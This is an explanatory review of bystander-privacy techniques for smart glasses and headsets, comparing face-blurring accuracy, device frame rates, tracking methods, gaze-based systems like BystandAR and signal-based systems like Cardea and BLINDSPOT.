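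How well face-blurring tools work depends heavily on the footage. In an independent test, Buettner and colleagues filmed streets from a car and from a small vehicle on a cycle lane, then hand-labelled 349 faces in 300 frames. They counted a face as protected only if the blur covered at least 80% of its box. At its default threshold of 0.9, EgoBlur protected 42.7% of the faces, with 3 false detections (blurs where there was no face). At 0.5 it protected 59.9%, with 148 false detections. A free tool called deface protected 96.6%, with 414 false detections. The team's own pipeline, which combines several large general-purpose models, protected 97.1%, with 149 false detections, but took about 3 seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card.

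The result does not contradict Meta's figures, because Meta developed EgoBlur for recordings from its Aria glasses, while street scenes contain small faces and faces behind windscreens. But those figures may not hold for a wearer walking beside traffic. The ranking also depends on what counts as protection. On a public set of driving images whose labels enclose the whole head, deface located 84.8% of the faces but passed the 80% coverage test for only 15.9% of them.

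### Frame rates on three headsets

Live systems have to detect, track and hide faces in the time between frames, on whatever processor the device has. Bukhari and colleagues surveyed 15 systems for protecting people or scenes from cameras and found that researchers had usually measured speed on only one device. Devices are hard to compare fairly because people never move in exactly the same way twice.

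EvaluatAR solves this by recording a scene once and replaying it. The experimenter puts on a headset and faces a screen, and a QR code next to the screen lets the software guide them to the same viewing position each time. As the video plays, the software supplies sensor data from the original session, such as eye movements, and logs the frame rate and how each face is treated. Bukhari and colleagues used three headsets: Microsoft's HoloLens 2, the Magic Leap 2 and Meta's Quest 3.

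Bukhari and colleagues began with BystandAR, a 2023 system that hides everyone the wearer does not appear to be engaged with. Its designers had tested it only on the HoloLens 2. BystandAR can save time by detecting faces only in some frames and reusing the known positions in between. Bukhari's team tried skipping 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 frames between detections, with a person who kept still, moved slowly or moved quickly.

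Skipping more frames raised the frame rate on all three headsets, whatever the movement. The Magic Leap 2 was always fastest, followed by the Quest 3, with the HoloLens 2 well behind. For each headset, the team chose the smallest setting beyond which the frame rate hardly improved. This was 2 for the Magic Leap 2, 4 for the Quest 3 and 8 for the HoloLens 2, so the slowest headset goes longest without checking where the faces are.

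The error caused by skipping frames can be estimated from walking speed. Someone crossing the view at 1.2 m per second moves 32 cm during eight frames at 30 frames per second. That is twice the width of a face, so a box that stayed still would no longer cover any of the face. At 15 frames per second the distance doubles. BystandAR stores each face as a position in the room, which should keep the box in place when the wearer's head turns, but a walking bystander still moves out of the box before the next detection. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software collection for hiding faces, uses the same shortcut for video and describes the loss of accuracy as marginal, which is true only if faces move little between detections.

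Processing also slows as more faces come into view. Bukhari and colleagues tested BystandAR on scenes with 1 to 12 people. As the number grew, the frame rate fell most steeply on the Quest 3 and least on the HoloLens 2, where it was already so low that it had little room to fall. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou found that once eight people were in view, their phone's graphics processor needed more than 33.3 milliseconds per frame, which causes the phone to drop frames or fall behind. They suggest moving detection to a dedicated AI chip, or running it occasionally with a lightweight tracker in between.

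The second system in EvaluatAR was modelled on Cardea, an earlier design in which bystanders control the blurring of their faces with hand gestures. Besides finding faces, the software has to find hands, recognise gestures and work out whose hands they are, all on the headset and for every frame. It ran at about 7 frames per second on the Magic Leap 2 and 5.5 on the Quest 3. It crashed so often on the HoloLens 2 that the team gave up measuring it there.

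This version searches every frame before releasing it, so slow processing makes the video jerky and delays the response to a gesture, but does not expose faces as skipping frames does. A designer with too little computing power has to choose between slowing the video and skipping frames, and users notice jerky video much sooner than they notice a stranger's uncovered face.

Neural networks are often compressed to run faster by storing their numbers with 8 bits each instead of 16 or 32, with some loss of accuracy. But when Bukhari and colleagues replaced the face, hand and gesture models with 8-bit versions, the system became slower on both headsets, probably because the software library running the models had no fast 8-bit routines for these processors and spent time converting numbers back and forth. The face detector took up most of the time in every condition. Accuracy also fell, and in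 one condition with two people in view, the system using compressed models never applied the requested protection correctly. The result is specific to that library and those chips, but it shows that makers have to test a compressed detector on the product itself.

### Swapped identities

Detection only finds the faces in each frame, so the software must also track them between frames to keep hiding the same people. If the tracker confuses two people who pass each other, the software may blur the wearer's friend and uncover the stranger.

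BystandAR's original tracker can confuse people who stand close together. It places a virtual box in the room at the position of each face and links a new detection to the first existing box that overlaps it. When two people are close together, the detection may overlap both boxes, and the tracker picks the first one regardless of whose face it is.

Bukhari and colleagues replayed three short videos to it on the Magic Leap 2, ten times each. In the first the faces overlapped, in the second two people crossed slowly in front of each other, and in the third they crossed fast. A trial passed if everyone ended up with the right protection. The original tracker passed 4, 6 and 5 of the ten trials for the three videos. Of its 15 failures, 14 were swaps. In the remaining one, the software lost the hidden face and treated it as a new person when it reappeared.

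They then tried four replacements. The simplest predicts that a face will move as far in the next frame as it did in the last, and matches the new detection to the nearest prediction. If *x* is the measured position, the prediction is

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1}$$

This prediction amplifies small measurement errors. If each measurement has an independent error of typical size σ, the prediction's typical error is √5 σ, more than twice as large.

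A Kalman filter reduces the problem by keeping running estimates of position and velocity. It predicts the next position from these, and when a new measurement *z* arrives it moves only part of the way towards it:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \hat{x} + K(z - \hat{x})$$

The factor *K* lies between 0 and 1. The filter sets it low when measurements are noisy compared with its predictions, so a single bad measurement has less effect. While a face is hidden behind another and no measurement arrives, the filter can continue from its last estimates. Of the two remaining replacements, one matched faces by their distance from the wearer, and the other used a weighted mix of distance (80%) and the Kalman prediction (20%).

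| Trials passed, out of 10 | Overlapping faces | Slow crossing | Fast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tracker | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Prediction from the last two positions | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Distance from the wearer | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Kalman prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Kalman prediction and distance | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Kalman prediction passed all 30 trials. The mixed method matched it on two videos but failed on the slow crossing, where the two people were presumably at similar distances for longer. Testing only the other two videos would have shown no difference between the methods.

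This is good evidence that the original tracker needs replacing, but weaker evidence that the new one is reliable. A method that failed one time in ten would still pass 30 independent trials about 4% of the time. These 30 trials were not independent, because they repeated the same three videos, which the team had assembled from stock footage to produce the crossings. People in a crowd stop or change direction while out of sight, which makes predictions from their past movement wrong. None of the EvaluatAR tests included live bystanders, and the headsets displayed no graphics of their own, which would have competed with the detector for computing time.

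### Glasses, phone or cloud

The software that finds and tracks faces can run on the glasses, on the wearer's phone or on a company's servers. Each step away from the camera provides more computing power, but unaltered images travel further before the software hides any faces.

The glasses have the least energy available. *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI* (2025) estimates that they can carry a battery of about 3 watt-hours, roughly a third or less of a phone's. Over a 15-hour day, this allows an average of 200 milliwatts for everything the glasses do.

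The closest measurement to face detection on the glasses themselves comes from *OpenGlass* (2026), a low-power prototype. Each run of its vision model took 78.3 milliseconds and 5.2 millijoules, an average of 67.4 milliwatts. Running continuously, about 13 times per second, the model would use a third of the all-day power allowance. However, it was not a face detector, and its input came from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so produces much less data than a normal camera. Finding a 20-pixel face in a full colour frame would probably take considerably more energy.

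Redacting faces before sending an occasional picture uses so little energy that battery life is no reason to skip it. Starting up the OpenGlass sensor and processor and running the model once takes about 0.1 joule, and a 3-watt-hour battery holds 10,800 joules. Even if a real face detector used a hundred times as much, redacting the picture sent with one question to an assistant would take about a thousandth of the charge.

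Continuous video uses more power, mainly because of the camera and the radio. *EventHOI* (2026) measured a prototype built from the kind of parts hobbyists use for smart glasses. Running its colour camera at one frame per second added about 0.6 watts, three times the all-day allowance, and streaming the pictures over Wi-Fi added another 0.4. Together they would drain a small 200 mAh battery in about 0.7 hours. *EgoTrigger* (2025) found a similar increase from the radio in a larger prototype based on a Raspberry Pi 5 computer, which drew 4.97 watts while capturing continuously and 5.51 watts when it also transmitted. Commercial glasses use more efficient chips than these prototypes.

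Those figures are a reason to hide faces on the glasses. At one frame per second, Wi-Fi on the EventHOI prototype used about 400 millijoules per frame, some 77 times as much as one run of the OpenGlass model. A face detector on the glasses could therefore use far more energy than that model and still use less than sending the frame to a phone. The saving disappears if the wearer wants the video on the phone anyway, because the glasses then have to transmit it.

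A phone is the practical middle ground for live video. The phone Al Aaraj and Markopoulou used kept up with 30 frames per second for up to seven people. Gao and colleagues report that BystandARIA, the pair's earlier system for Meta's Aria glasses, did its processing off the glasses and took 50 milliseconds per frame, which limits it to 20 frames per second.

A device can process saved recordings later, using a slower and more accurate detector. At the speeds Meta gives for EgoBlur Gen 2, a ten-second clip takes about 6 seconds on a graphics processor and 7.5 minutes on an ordinary processor. The wearer might let the phone do this overnight while it charges, but until it finishes, they can open, post or search the unblurred copy.

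## Deciding automatically whom to hide

Once software has found the faces in a picture, it needs a rule for which ones to hide. The rule starts with a default, which is how the software treats a face before it has any evidence about the person.

### Hide first or show first

Google Street View blurs every face it detects, which barely affects its users because they come to see streets. Hasan, Crandall and colleagues, in *Automatically Detecting Bystanders in Photos to Reduce Privacy Risks* (2020), point out that blurring every face would ruin an ordinary personal photo. Corbett, David-John and colleagues, in *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience* (2023), describe a headset app that would not work if every face were blurred. It recognises visiting relatives and displays their names to a wearer with Alzheimer's disease. The app needs a visiting brother's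 face, but not the faces of the other patients in the room.

Research systems for headsets and phones therefore usually hide some people and show others. A default-hide system keeps a face hidden until something releases it, while a default-show system keeps it visible until someone asks for protection. The gesture system that Bukhari and colleagues modelled on Cardea uses default-show, with an open palm to request blurring and a V sign to cancel it. The phone system built by Al Aaraj and Markopoulou can also start with the face visible and blur it when the person swipes a hand across it.

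Default-show does not inconvenience the wearer until someone objects, but it requires bystanders to notice the camera, know the signal and give it in time, which a small child or someone facing the other way will not manage. Default-hide inconveniences the wearer instead, because a friend may stay masked for the first seconds of a recording. The main argument for default-hide is that the wearer can still see the friend directly and an app can often wait for a later frame, whereas nobody can take back a face image that an app has already received. This argument is weaker for someone filming a birthday, who cannot repeat the masked seconds.

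### How BystandAR chooses a subject

*BystandAR* (Corbett, David-John and colleagues, 2023) hides everyone at first, then reveals faces according to the wearer's gaze and voice. The system, built for the HoloLens 2 headset, is meant to stop a malicious app that gets camera access for an ordinary purpose and then secretly analyses the people in view. It sits between the camera and the apps, which receive only masked frames. The prototype was itself an app, and the HoloLens 2 runs only one app at a time, so a working product would have to be part of the operating system.

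The prototype checked every eighth frame for faces and kept a virtual box at each face's position in the room. It initially labelled every new face "bystander".

The eye tracker meanwhile follows the wearer's gaze. Whenever the wearer looks at a box, BystandAR adds to that face's record of attention. It keeps a separate record of when the wearer looks at the face while speaking, using the headset's microphones to detect speech. Speech alone does not count, because it does not show which face the wearer is addressing.

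BystandAR uses this history because eyes wander in conversation. If it relied on the current gaze alone, a glance at a passer-by would release that person's face. Let *L* be the time since BystandAR first detected a face, *G* the part of it during which the wearer looked at the face, and *V* the part during which the wearer looked and spoke. The face becomes a subject if

$$\frac{G}{L} \ge 0.25 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{V}{L} \ge 0.15$$

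Corbett and colleagues based these thresholds on psychological studies. People look at a conversation partner more than 60% of the time on average, and about 73% while listening, but as little as 41% while speaking. Eye contact with a stranger becomes unwelcome after about 3.3 seconds. The threshold with voice is lower because looking at someone while speaking is stronger evidence of a conversation.

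Measuring attention as a share of time makes the result depend on how long a face has been in view. If a colleague sits in view for ten minutes before the wearer turns to them, the wearer must then look at them for 200 seconds without a break before *G*/*L* reaches 25%. For a face that has just appeared, a brief glance can make up most of its time in view, and the published algorithm sets no minimum viewing time to prevent this.

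In its last step, BystandAR covers each bystander's face with a solid block, because software can sometimes reverse a blur. It also flattens the face in the depth image, which could otherwise reveal the face's shape. A subject's face is visible only while the wearer is looking at it, and the subject is relabelled a bystander if their share of the wearer's attention falls below the threshold. When a wearer talks to two friends, an app therefore receives one face at a time.

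The headset ran at 52.6 frames per second while no app was requesting images and at 33.6 while BystandAR was supplying masked images. Processor load rose from 45% to 72%, and Corbett and colleagues estimated that the system would shorten the headset's two-to-three-hour battery life by 12 to 15 minutes.

### What the 98% measures

Sixteen people took part in eleven test sessions. The wearer spent three minutes questioning a partner seated about 2 m away, with one to three bystanders nearby, and then the two swapped roles. The prototype saved every tenth masked frame. Corbett and colleagues ran DeepFace, a face analysis program, on the saved frames and counted a failure whenever it found a bystander's face with at least 90% confidence.

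The protection rate, the share of detected bystander faces that were masked, was 98.14%. For subjects, the partner's face was visible in 96.27% of the frames in which the wearer was looking at the partner.

Both figures are therefore shares of faces in frames, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of bystanders and subjects. If the failures were spread evenly, each bystander's face would be visible for about 3.3 seconds of a three-minute conversation. The test may also miss some failures, because it counted an uncovered face as protected if DeepFace did not detect it.

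Other sessions used stricter thresholds, 50% for gaze alone and 30% for gaze with voice, and achieved 99.32% protection and 93.63% subject availability. Corbett and colleagues called the difference in protection marginal and recommended the lower thresholds. But the lower thresholds left 1.86% of bystander faces exposed, nearly three times the 0.68% left exposed by the stricter ones. A designer who put bystanders first would choose the stricter setting and accept that the friend's face is missing from 6% of frames instead of 4%.

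Movement caused about half of the exposures. In the main sessions, bystanders who crossed the whole view were protected as well as those who kept still, but in a separate comparison the protection rate was 97.3% for bystanders who kept still and 88.3% for one who moved. Corbett and colleagues calculated that a face could move out from under its mask at 0.97 m per second, but the limit falls to about 0.63 m per second at 33.6 frames per second, the rate while an app is receiving images. No bystander walked in front of the partner, so the identity swaps that Bukhari and colleagues later found would not have shown up in the test.

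The same comparison shows the value of information from the wearer. The other system was a classifier by David Darling and colleagues that judges each face from the image alone, using head pose, gaze direction, sharpness and distance. When the only person in view was someone the wearer was ignoring, BystandAR hid the face in every frame, but the classifier labelled the person a subject every time and never hid the face.

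### Subjects and bystanders in photos

An ordinary photo doesn't record where the photographer was looking, so a classifier has to tell subjects from bystanders using the picture itself. Hasan and colleagues began by studying how people make this distinction. They defined a subject as someone important to the meaning of the photo, for example because the photographer meant to capture them, and a bystander as anyone else.

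They took 2,583 photos with one to five people in each, marked one person at a time and showed the results to paid online workers in the United States. At least three workers rated each person on a scale from "definitely a bystander" to "definitely a subject", and the average rating determined the label. After discarding images that did not show a real person, the team had 2,287 subjects, 1,515 bystanders and 278 people whom the ratings did not place in either group. All the raters agreed with the final label for only about a third of the images.

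The raters' most common reason for choosing "subject" was that the photo focused on the person, and for "bystander" that it did not. They also scored each person on several qualities. Together with the person's size in the picture, three of these best predicted the label: whether the person was posing, whether the photographer had intended to capture them, and whether a similar-looking stranger could replace them without changing the photo's purpose. Replaceable people were much less likely to be labelled subjects, while posing and large size made that label more likely. Distance from the centre mattered too, but Hasan and colleagues left it out of the final model. They did not use gaze towards the camera as a cue. The closest survey measure was whether the person seemed aware of the camera, which they dropped because the other answers already predicted it.

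Because software cannot measure replaceability directly, Hasan and colleagues used existing models to extract information about the person's body, joint positions and facial expression. They trained more models to predict the raters' scores from this information, and a final classifier to turn those predictions and the person's size into a label.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
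|---|---|
| Pixels of the cropped person | 66% |
| Size, distance from the centre and number of people | 76% |
| Extracted information on body, joints and expression | 78% |
| Size and the predicted scores for the three qualities | 85% |
| Size and the raters' own scores for the three qualities | 86% |

Labelling everyone a subject would be right 60% of the time, so 66% is a poor result. The full method reached 93% accuracy on images where all the raters agreed and 80% where two-thirds did. On 600 people from a different photo collection, it was right 84.3% of the time. All these tests excluded the undecided cases. If the errors fell equally on both groups, an accuracy of 85% would leave about one bystander in seven visible. Requiring stronger evidence before labelling anyone a subject would hide more bystanders, but it would also hide more subjects.

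Niu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) note in *Everyone's Privacy Matters!* that the method of Hasan and colleagues needs the whole body to be visible, but close-up photos on social media often cut it off. Niu and colleagues' classifier works mainly from the face and also compares it with the rest of the photo. It was 95.8% accurate on social media images, against 92.7% for Darling's method and 82.7% for that of Hasan and colleagues. On other photos the figures were 93.2%, 87.3% and 75.3%. Niu and colleagues built the test sets themselves, but one would expect close-ups to produce a larger gain over the whole-body method.

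Vision-language models, which process images and text together, may be able to use more of the scene. Raters in the 2020 study often said that someone was a subject because they were interacting with another subject, a relationship that the classifier of Hasan and colleagues ignored. Some recent work with these models addresses a different question. *PrivLEX* (Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, 2026) uses one to detect legally defined kinds of personal data in a picture, without training examples labelled with those concepts. It then uses the detected concepts to classify the image's privacy, so a person can see the reasons for the result. This could support a warning before someone posts a photo, but it does not pick out which face to blur.

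### Attention and consent

BystandAR leaves a face visible when the wearer is paying attention to it. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou object that attention does not show consent. They give the example of a wearer asking a stranger for directions. The wearer looks at and speaks to the stranger, so the system leaves the stranger's face visible, and the stranger cannot refuse.

BystandAR's thresholds would give little protection to a stranger whom the wearer approaches. The system has only a short history of that person, and the wearer has been looking at them for most of it, so the label changes to "subject" almost at once. If the Harvard students' software had received its pictures through BystandAR, the system would probably have hidden the other passengers and released the faces of the people the students were talking to.

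Corbett and colleagues concede that a malicious wearer can expose a bystander by staring, though they expect people to notice. The BystandAR paper defines a subject as a person with whom the wearer intends to interact. In the same team's overview article, the person must also have given some form of consent, and becomes a bystander again on withdrawing it. Gaze and voice are evidence of the wearer's intention, but not of what the other person wants.

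Photo classifiers can make the same mistake. The women in the secretly filmed pick-up videos were the intended targets, so they count as subjects under Hasan and colleagues' definition. Niu and colleagues criticise such definitions for taking the photographer's point of view and ignoring privacy. Posing is better evidence of consent than the photographer's attention because it is the photographed person's own act. But someone who smiles for a friend's camera has agreed to be photographed and may still not want face recognition software to process the photo or strangers to see it online.

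Automatic systems protect people at scale without asking them to do anything. Hasan and colleagues argue that systems relying on bystanders to signal their wishes put the work on the people whose privacy is at risk, and that a visible signal can itself reveal something private. Their classifier can also process the billions of photos already in storage, whose bystanders had no chance to signal. If a headset wearer were paying attention to one of thirty customers in a café, BystandAR would try to hide the other 29, even if none of them had noticed the headset.

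This is a strong argument for hiding people who receive no attention, but the objection about the person the wearer is talking to still stands. A system could also hide that person's face until they agreed, either by a signal or through an earlier registration. This would be somewhat less convenient for the wearer, mostly in conversations with people they have just met, whom the present rule protects least.

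## Signals a bystander can send: gestures, tags, lights and radio

A signal lets a bystander refuse or agree regardless of what the wearer is looking at. For it to work, the camera has to recognise the signal, connect it to the right face and keep following the request as people move around.

A camera that receives a bystander's privacy request must match it to the right face. If a phone broadcast "blur me" over Bluetooth in a room of ten people, the camera could not tell whose face to blur. Ashok, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) call this the association problem in *Do Not Share! Invisible Light Beacons for Signaling Preferences to Privacy-Respecting Cameras*. Face recognition could solve it, but the camera would have to analyse everyone's face to protect one person, who would also have to supply a picture in advance. Most designs instead use something on the bystander's body that the camera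 can see or locate.

### Hats, badges and hand signs

In *Respectful Cameras*, Schiff, Meingast and colleagues (2009) asked people who wanted to stay anonymous in surveillance video to wear a coloured hat or vest. Their software found the marker by its colour, used it to estimate the position and size of the face, and covered the face with a solid ellipse. They tested it with people crossing paths, changing light and a moving camera, and reported a miss rate below 2%. A hat or vest is larger than a face and easier to find from behind or at a distance. CITRIS's *Respectful Cameras for Security with Privacy* describes experiments at a construction site, where such clothing is normal. On a street, the software would also cover the faces of people who happened to be wearing a hat or vest of the same colour.

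A printed tag can carry more information. Bo, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy.Tag*, designed a QR code, 5 to 10 cm across, to be worn on the upper body. The code lists the websites that may or may not show the person's face, or links to a longer policy. If the software detects a tag but cannot read it, it hides the face. To pair tags with faces, the software uses the size, position and angle of each face to work out where on the body a tag could be, then picks the closest one. In an office, 96% of its pairings were right and it found 77% of the true pairs. In a park it found 78% of the true pairs, but only 77% of its pairings were right.

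Pallas, Ulbricht and colleagues (2014), in *Offlinetags*, proposed four symbols for stickers and badges: "No photos", "Blur me", "Upload me" (sharing is fine, but not tagging or face recognition) and "Tag me" (anything is fine). Each is a black shape inside a bold black circle. The colours are only for people, so software can read the symbols in greyscale photos too. Pallas and colleagues wrote a demonstration program for a webcam, but conceded that people could easily get around automatic enforcement. They expected the symbols to work partly because photographers would have to ignore an explicit request, which could restrain a careless smart-glasses wearer but not a hostile one.

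The antivirus company AVG developed a similar "Do Not Snap" badge, with software to blur the face of anyone displaying it. AVG's design director told Business Insider that the easiest example was children, who often don't know that someone is photographing them. A badge helps here because a parent can pin it on the child.

Ashok and colleagues fixed two infrared LEDs to a pair of spectacles to send a signal that a phone's camera could detect but people could not see. The LEDs blinked a 13-bit code. The software searched for the code only within detected faces, which removed most false detections and identified who had made the request. Indoors, at up to 3 m, it detected 98.5% of the codes, with a false positive rate of at most 2%.

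The camera reads the code while the photographer is composing the picture. Ashok and colleagues found that a median of 1.2 seconds passed between opening the camera app and taking the photo. At 15 bits per second the code takes 0.87 seconds, so a quick photographer could take the photo before the code finished. Raising the rate to 25 bits per second did not help, because neighbouring bits ran together at the camera's 30 frames per second and errors rose sharply.

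Shu, Zheng and Hui (2016) objected in *Cardea* that few people would wear a QR code in public and that a printed marker cannot change when the situation does. In their system, a registered user could show an open palm to refuse a photo or a V sign to accept it, overriding their stored preferences. The software matched each gesture to the nearest face, so users had to hold their hand close to their own face.

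Cardea recognised 97.9% of V signs, which give permission, but only 77.3% of palms, which refuse it, so it missed refusals about eleven times as often as permissions. Palms were harder to recognise when hands appeared smaller in the picture, and Shu and colleagues trained the system on fewer palms (3,503) than V signs (4,712). Stored preferences sometimes made up for a missed gesture, so Cardea hid 80.4% of the faces it should have hidden. These results came from five volunteers and 224 photos, after Shu and colleagues had discarded every photo in which the software failed to detect a face. Including those photos would have lowered the 80.4% figure.

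### Three signals in one system

BLINDSPOT, a phone-based system that Al Aaraj and Markopoulou published in December 2025, accepts a hand swipe, a blinking light or a radio message, but handles only one type of signal at a time. Bystanders do not register or supply a picture, and the phone blurs faces before storing or transmitting the video.

For the swipe, the software tracks 21 points on each hand and averages three of them to find the centre of the palm. A moving hand counts as a swipe if the palm has travelled far enough sideways within the last 0.3 seconds:

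$$|x(t) - x(t')| > k\,w \quad \text{for some } t' \text{ with } 0 < t - t' \le 0.3 \text{ s}$$

Here *x* is the palm's horizontal position in the picture, *w* is the width of the face and *k* is a fixed fraction. If *k* were 1, someone with a face 16 cm wide would have to move their hand at 0.53 m per second or more. The hand and the face shrink in the same proportion with distance, so the required arm movement is the same at 1 m and at 3 m. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou write that people farther away can make a smaller swipe, but this is true only of the movement in the picture.

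A swipe from the bystander's left to their right requests blurring, and a swipe the other way cancels the request. The palm has to stay roughly level with the face, so most waving and talking with the hands doesn't count as a swipe. After each swipe, the software ignores that hand and that face for 1.5 seconds, so that bystanders don't cancel their own request by moving the hand back across their face as they lower it.

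For the light signal, the bystander carries an LED on the torso. Turning it on for one video frame sends a 1 and leaving it off sends a 0. The message has 18 bits:

| Part | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 6 | A fixed pattern that marks the start |
| Content | 8 | The request, such as "blur" or "unblur" |
| Check | 4 | A value computed from the other bits, to reveal errors |

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tried seven message lengths from 14 to 26 bits. Short messages are more vulnerable to noise, but long ones give movement more time to spoil a frame. With people walking at 1.2 m per second, 3 m from the camera, 18 bits worked best and got through in 90% of attempts. Sending 18 bits takes 0.6 seconds at 30 frames per second.

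The software looks for the LED only in a rectangle below each face. It keeps several possible messages and extends each one with every frame, adding a 1 if there is a bright spot nearby, or a 0 and a penalty if there is none. It then drops the least likely messages. Keeping several candidates means that one bad frame doesn't necessarily ruin the message. This is a version of the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most probable sequence behind noisy measurements.

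The fixed preamble and the check bits make accidental messages rare. A random sequence has a 1 in 64 chance of matching the preamble and a 1 in 16 chance of passing the check, so the chance of both is 1 in 1,024. If only two of the 256 possible contents are valid requests, the chance falls to about 1 in 131,000.

BLINDSPOT turns off the camera's automatic exposure and uses a short, fixed one so that it can tell whether the bystander's LED is on or off. This probably makes the wearer's video worse when the lighting changes.

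The radio signal comes from a tag that combines Bluetooth with ultra-wideband, a radio technology that measures distance from the travel time of very short pulses. Several antennas on the phone also let it work out the direction of the tag. The exchange works as follows:

1. The bystander sends a request from the tag over Bluetooth.
2. If the phone has not yet linked the tag to a face, it takes 15 ultra-wideband readings and averages the last three.
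3. It converts the tag's direction into a point in the picture.
4. If the point falls inside the box around a face, widened 2.5 times, the phone links the tag to that face and applies the request.

The widening allows for a tag carried at the shoulder, because people's shoulders are about 2.5 times as wide as their heads.

The third step treats direction as proportional to position. For a picture *W* pixels wide that covers an angle *F*, a tag at angle θ from the centre appears at

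$$x = W\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta}{F}\right)$$

For a picture 1,280 pixels wide covering 70°, the formula places a tag 10° to the right at about pixel 823. But an ordinary lens does not spread angles evenly, so in this example the formula is wrong by up to 33 pixels. At 10 m the widened box extends only about 25 pixels either side of the face's centre, so the phone could fail to apply a request from a distant person towards the edge of the picture.

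### Checking who sent the signal

Someone else could try to cancel a bystander's request. Suppose a bystander 4 m from the camera has asked for blurring, and an impostor 2 m from the camera, just outside the picture, reaches in and makes the cancelling swipe. In the image, the hand appears right beside the bystander's face. Software that matched the hand to the nearest face in the image would remove the bystander's blur.

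BLINDSPOT compares two estimates of distance to stop an impostor from signalling for a bystander. At 1 m, a face is 215 pixels high and the tips of the index and little fingers are 88 pixels apart. Both measurements halve when the distance doubles. If the bystander is 4 m away and the impostor is 2 m away, the face is about 54 pixels high and the fingertips are 44 pixels apart. The software calculates the two distances from these measurements and rejects the signal because they don't agree to within 10%. For a light, it estimates distance from the area of the bright spot, and for a radio tag it uses the measured distance.

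The check cannot tell apart two people at the same distance. At 3 m the tolerance is 30 cm either way, so an impostor beside the bystander would pass. The light message also contains no secret, so anyone with a suitable LED could send "unblur". A forged cancellation is worse than a forged request to blur, because it exposes someone instead of only spoiling the wearer's picture. A safer design would give each tag a secret key and accept a cancellation only from the tag that made the request. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tested accidental interference, such as movement in a crowd, and left replayed signals and forged radio messages to later work.

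The check can also reject genuine requests, because it assumes that all faces are the same size. A child whose face is 15% shorter than the one used for calibration appears 18% farther away than they are, so the software would treat the child's light or radio signal as a forgery. A swipe might still work, since a child's hand is smaller too.

Distance causes a similar problem for the light. The LED covers about 400 pixels at 1 m but about 4 at 10 m. Counting one pixel too many or too few at 10 m changes the estimated distance by 11% or 15%, which is outside the tolerance.

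### Keeping a request in force

BLINDSPOT stores a bystander's request with the tracked face, so the bystander does not need to keep signalling. This helps most with the radio tag, because once the phone has linked the tag to a face, later requests skip the ultra-wideband step and take effect immediately.

The request lasts only as long as the track. If the face is missing for more than a second, the software deletes the track and treats the face as new when it reappears. The bystander would apparently have to signal again, even if they had only turned to talk to someone behind them. With the radio tag, the phone also deletes the link and has to locate the tag again. This deletion is deliberate, because it stops an impostor from using an old link.

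Linking each request to a remembered face would avoid this, but BLINDSPOT does not use face recognition. It could instead store the tag's last request and apply it automatically whenever the tag reappears, though this would require more frequent ranging.

BLINDSPOT follows each face by its position in the picture, so it could confuse two people who cross paths, as happened in the tests of BystandAR. A tag linked to one person before the mix-up would then apply to the other person's face.

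### Accuracy, range and delay

Al Aaraj and Markopoulou tested each signal 20 times per person in every condition. Accuracy is the share of signals after which the software made the correct change to the correct face.

| Condition | Hand swipe | Light | Radio tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance | 3 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Standing, normal indoor light | 90–100% | 85–100% | 85–100% |
| Standing, bright light | 90% at 3 m | 85% at 3 m, 65% at 10 m | Light has no effect |
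| Standing, dim light | 85% at 3 m | 100% at 3 m, 90% at 10 m | Light has no effect |
| Walking, normal light | 90% at 3 m | 90% at 3 m, 80% at 10 m | 95% at 3 m and 10 m |
| Six people seated, 2–6 m away | 87.5% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Six people moving, 2–6 m away | 82.5% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Typical delay | 0.2 s | 0.65 s | 2 s |

With 20 trials, each failure lowers accuracy by five percentage points, so most differences between neighbouring figures mean little. The tests with six people had 120 trials each. When the six were moving, the swipe and the light differed by one success, and the radio tag had at least nine more than either.

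The light did worst in bright surroundings, because the software misidentified bright objects as the LED. The bright condition was 1,000 lux, which Al Aaraj and Markopoulou describe as outdoors on a sunny day, but direct sunlight is closer to 100,000 lux. The 65% result at 10 m may therefore overstate how well the light would work on a beach.

Only the swipe produced false triggers. With six people moving, the software changed a face without a request in 9.2% of trials. Depending on the direction of the movement, this error can uncover someone who has asked for protection. The check bits prevented false triggers with the light, and the radio tag sends an explicit message.

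The bystander's face stays visible until the request takes effect. At 30 frames per second, the camera records about 6 frames after a swipe, 20 after the light starts and 60 after a radio request. Sixty frames are plenty for a face search engine, and the video also contains everything the camera recorded before the bystander noticed it. A system that hides faces by default would avoid this exposure.

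The swipe loaded the phone's main processor the most because it needs a second vision model to find hands. With four people in view, it added 29.4 percentage points to the load, compared with 4.1 for the radio tag.

BLINDSPOT is a clear advance on Al Aaraj and Markopoulou's earlier system, BystandARIA, which also used LEDs but detected them by comparing successive frames. BystandARIA averaged 85% accuracy across lighting conditions and 80% at its maximum range of 4 m, at 20 frames per second. BLINDSPOT's light signal reached 85% accuracy at 10 m in normal light, at 30 frames per second. Part of the gain may come from the hardware, as BystandARIA was built for Meta's Aria glasses and BLINDSPOT for a phone. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou have not yet shown that BLINDSPOT can perform as well on glasses.

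### Battery life and the first users

Continuous ultra-wideband ranging would drain a small tag quickly. In five-minute tests, the tag used 67.4 milliwatts when it ranged all the time, 4.2 when it sent requests over Bluetooth and ranged only when necessary, and 0.5 when idle. At those rates, a coin cell holding about 650 milliwatt-hours would last roughly 10 hours, 6 days and 54 days. The phone had to locate the tag only twice in the Bluetooth test. The tag would use more power if its wearer kept leaving and re-entering the picture, because each return requires new ranging.

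Five people tried the radio tag, the swipe and the light. Four preferred the radio tag, mainly because nobody could see them using it, and one preferred the swipe, which needs no equipment. The swipe scored 4.6 out of 5 for ease, but two people ranked it last and some worried about looking odd or triggering it by accident.

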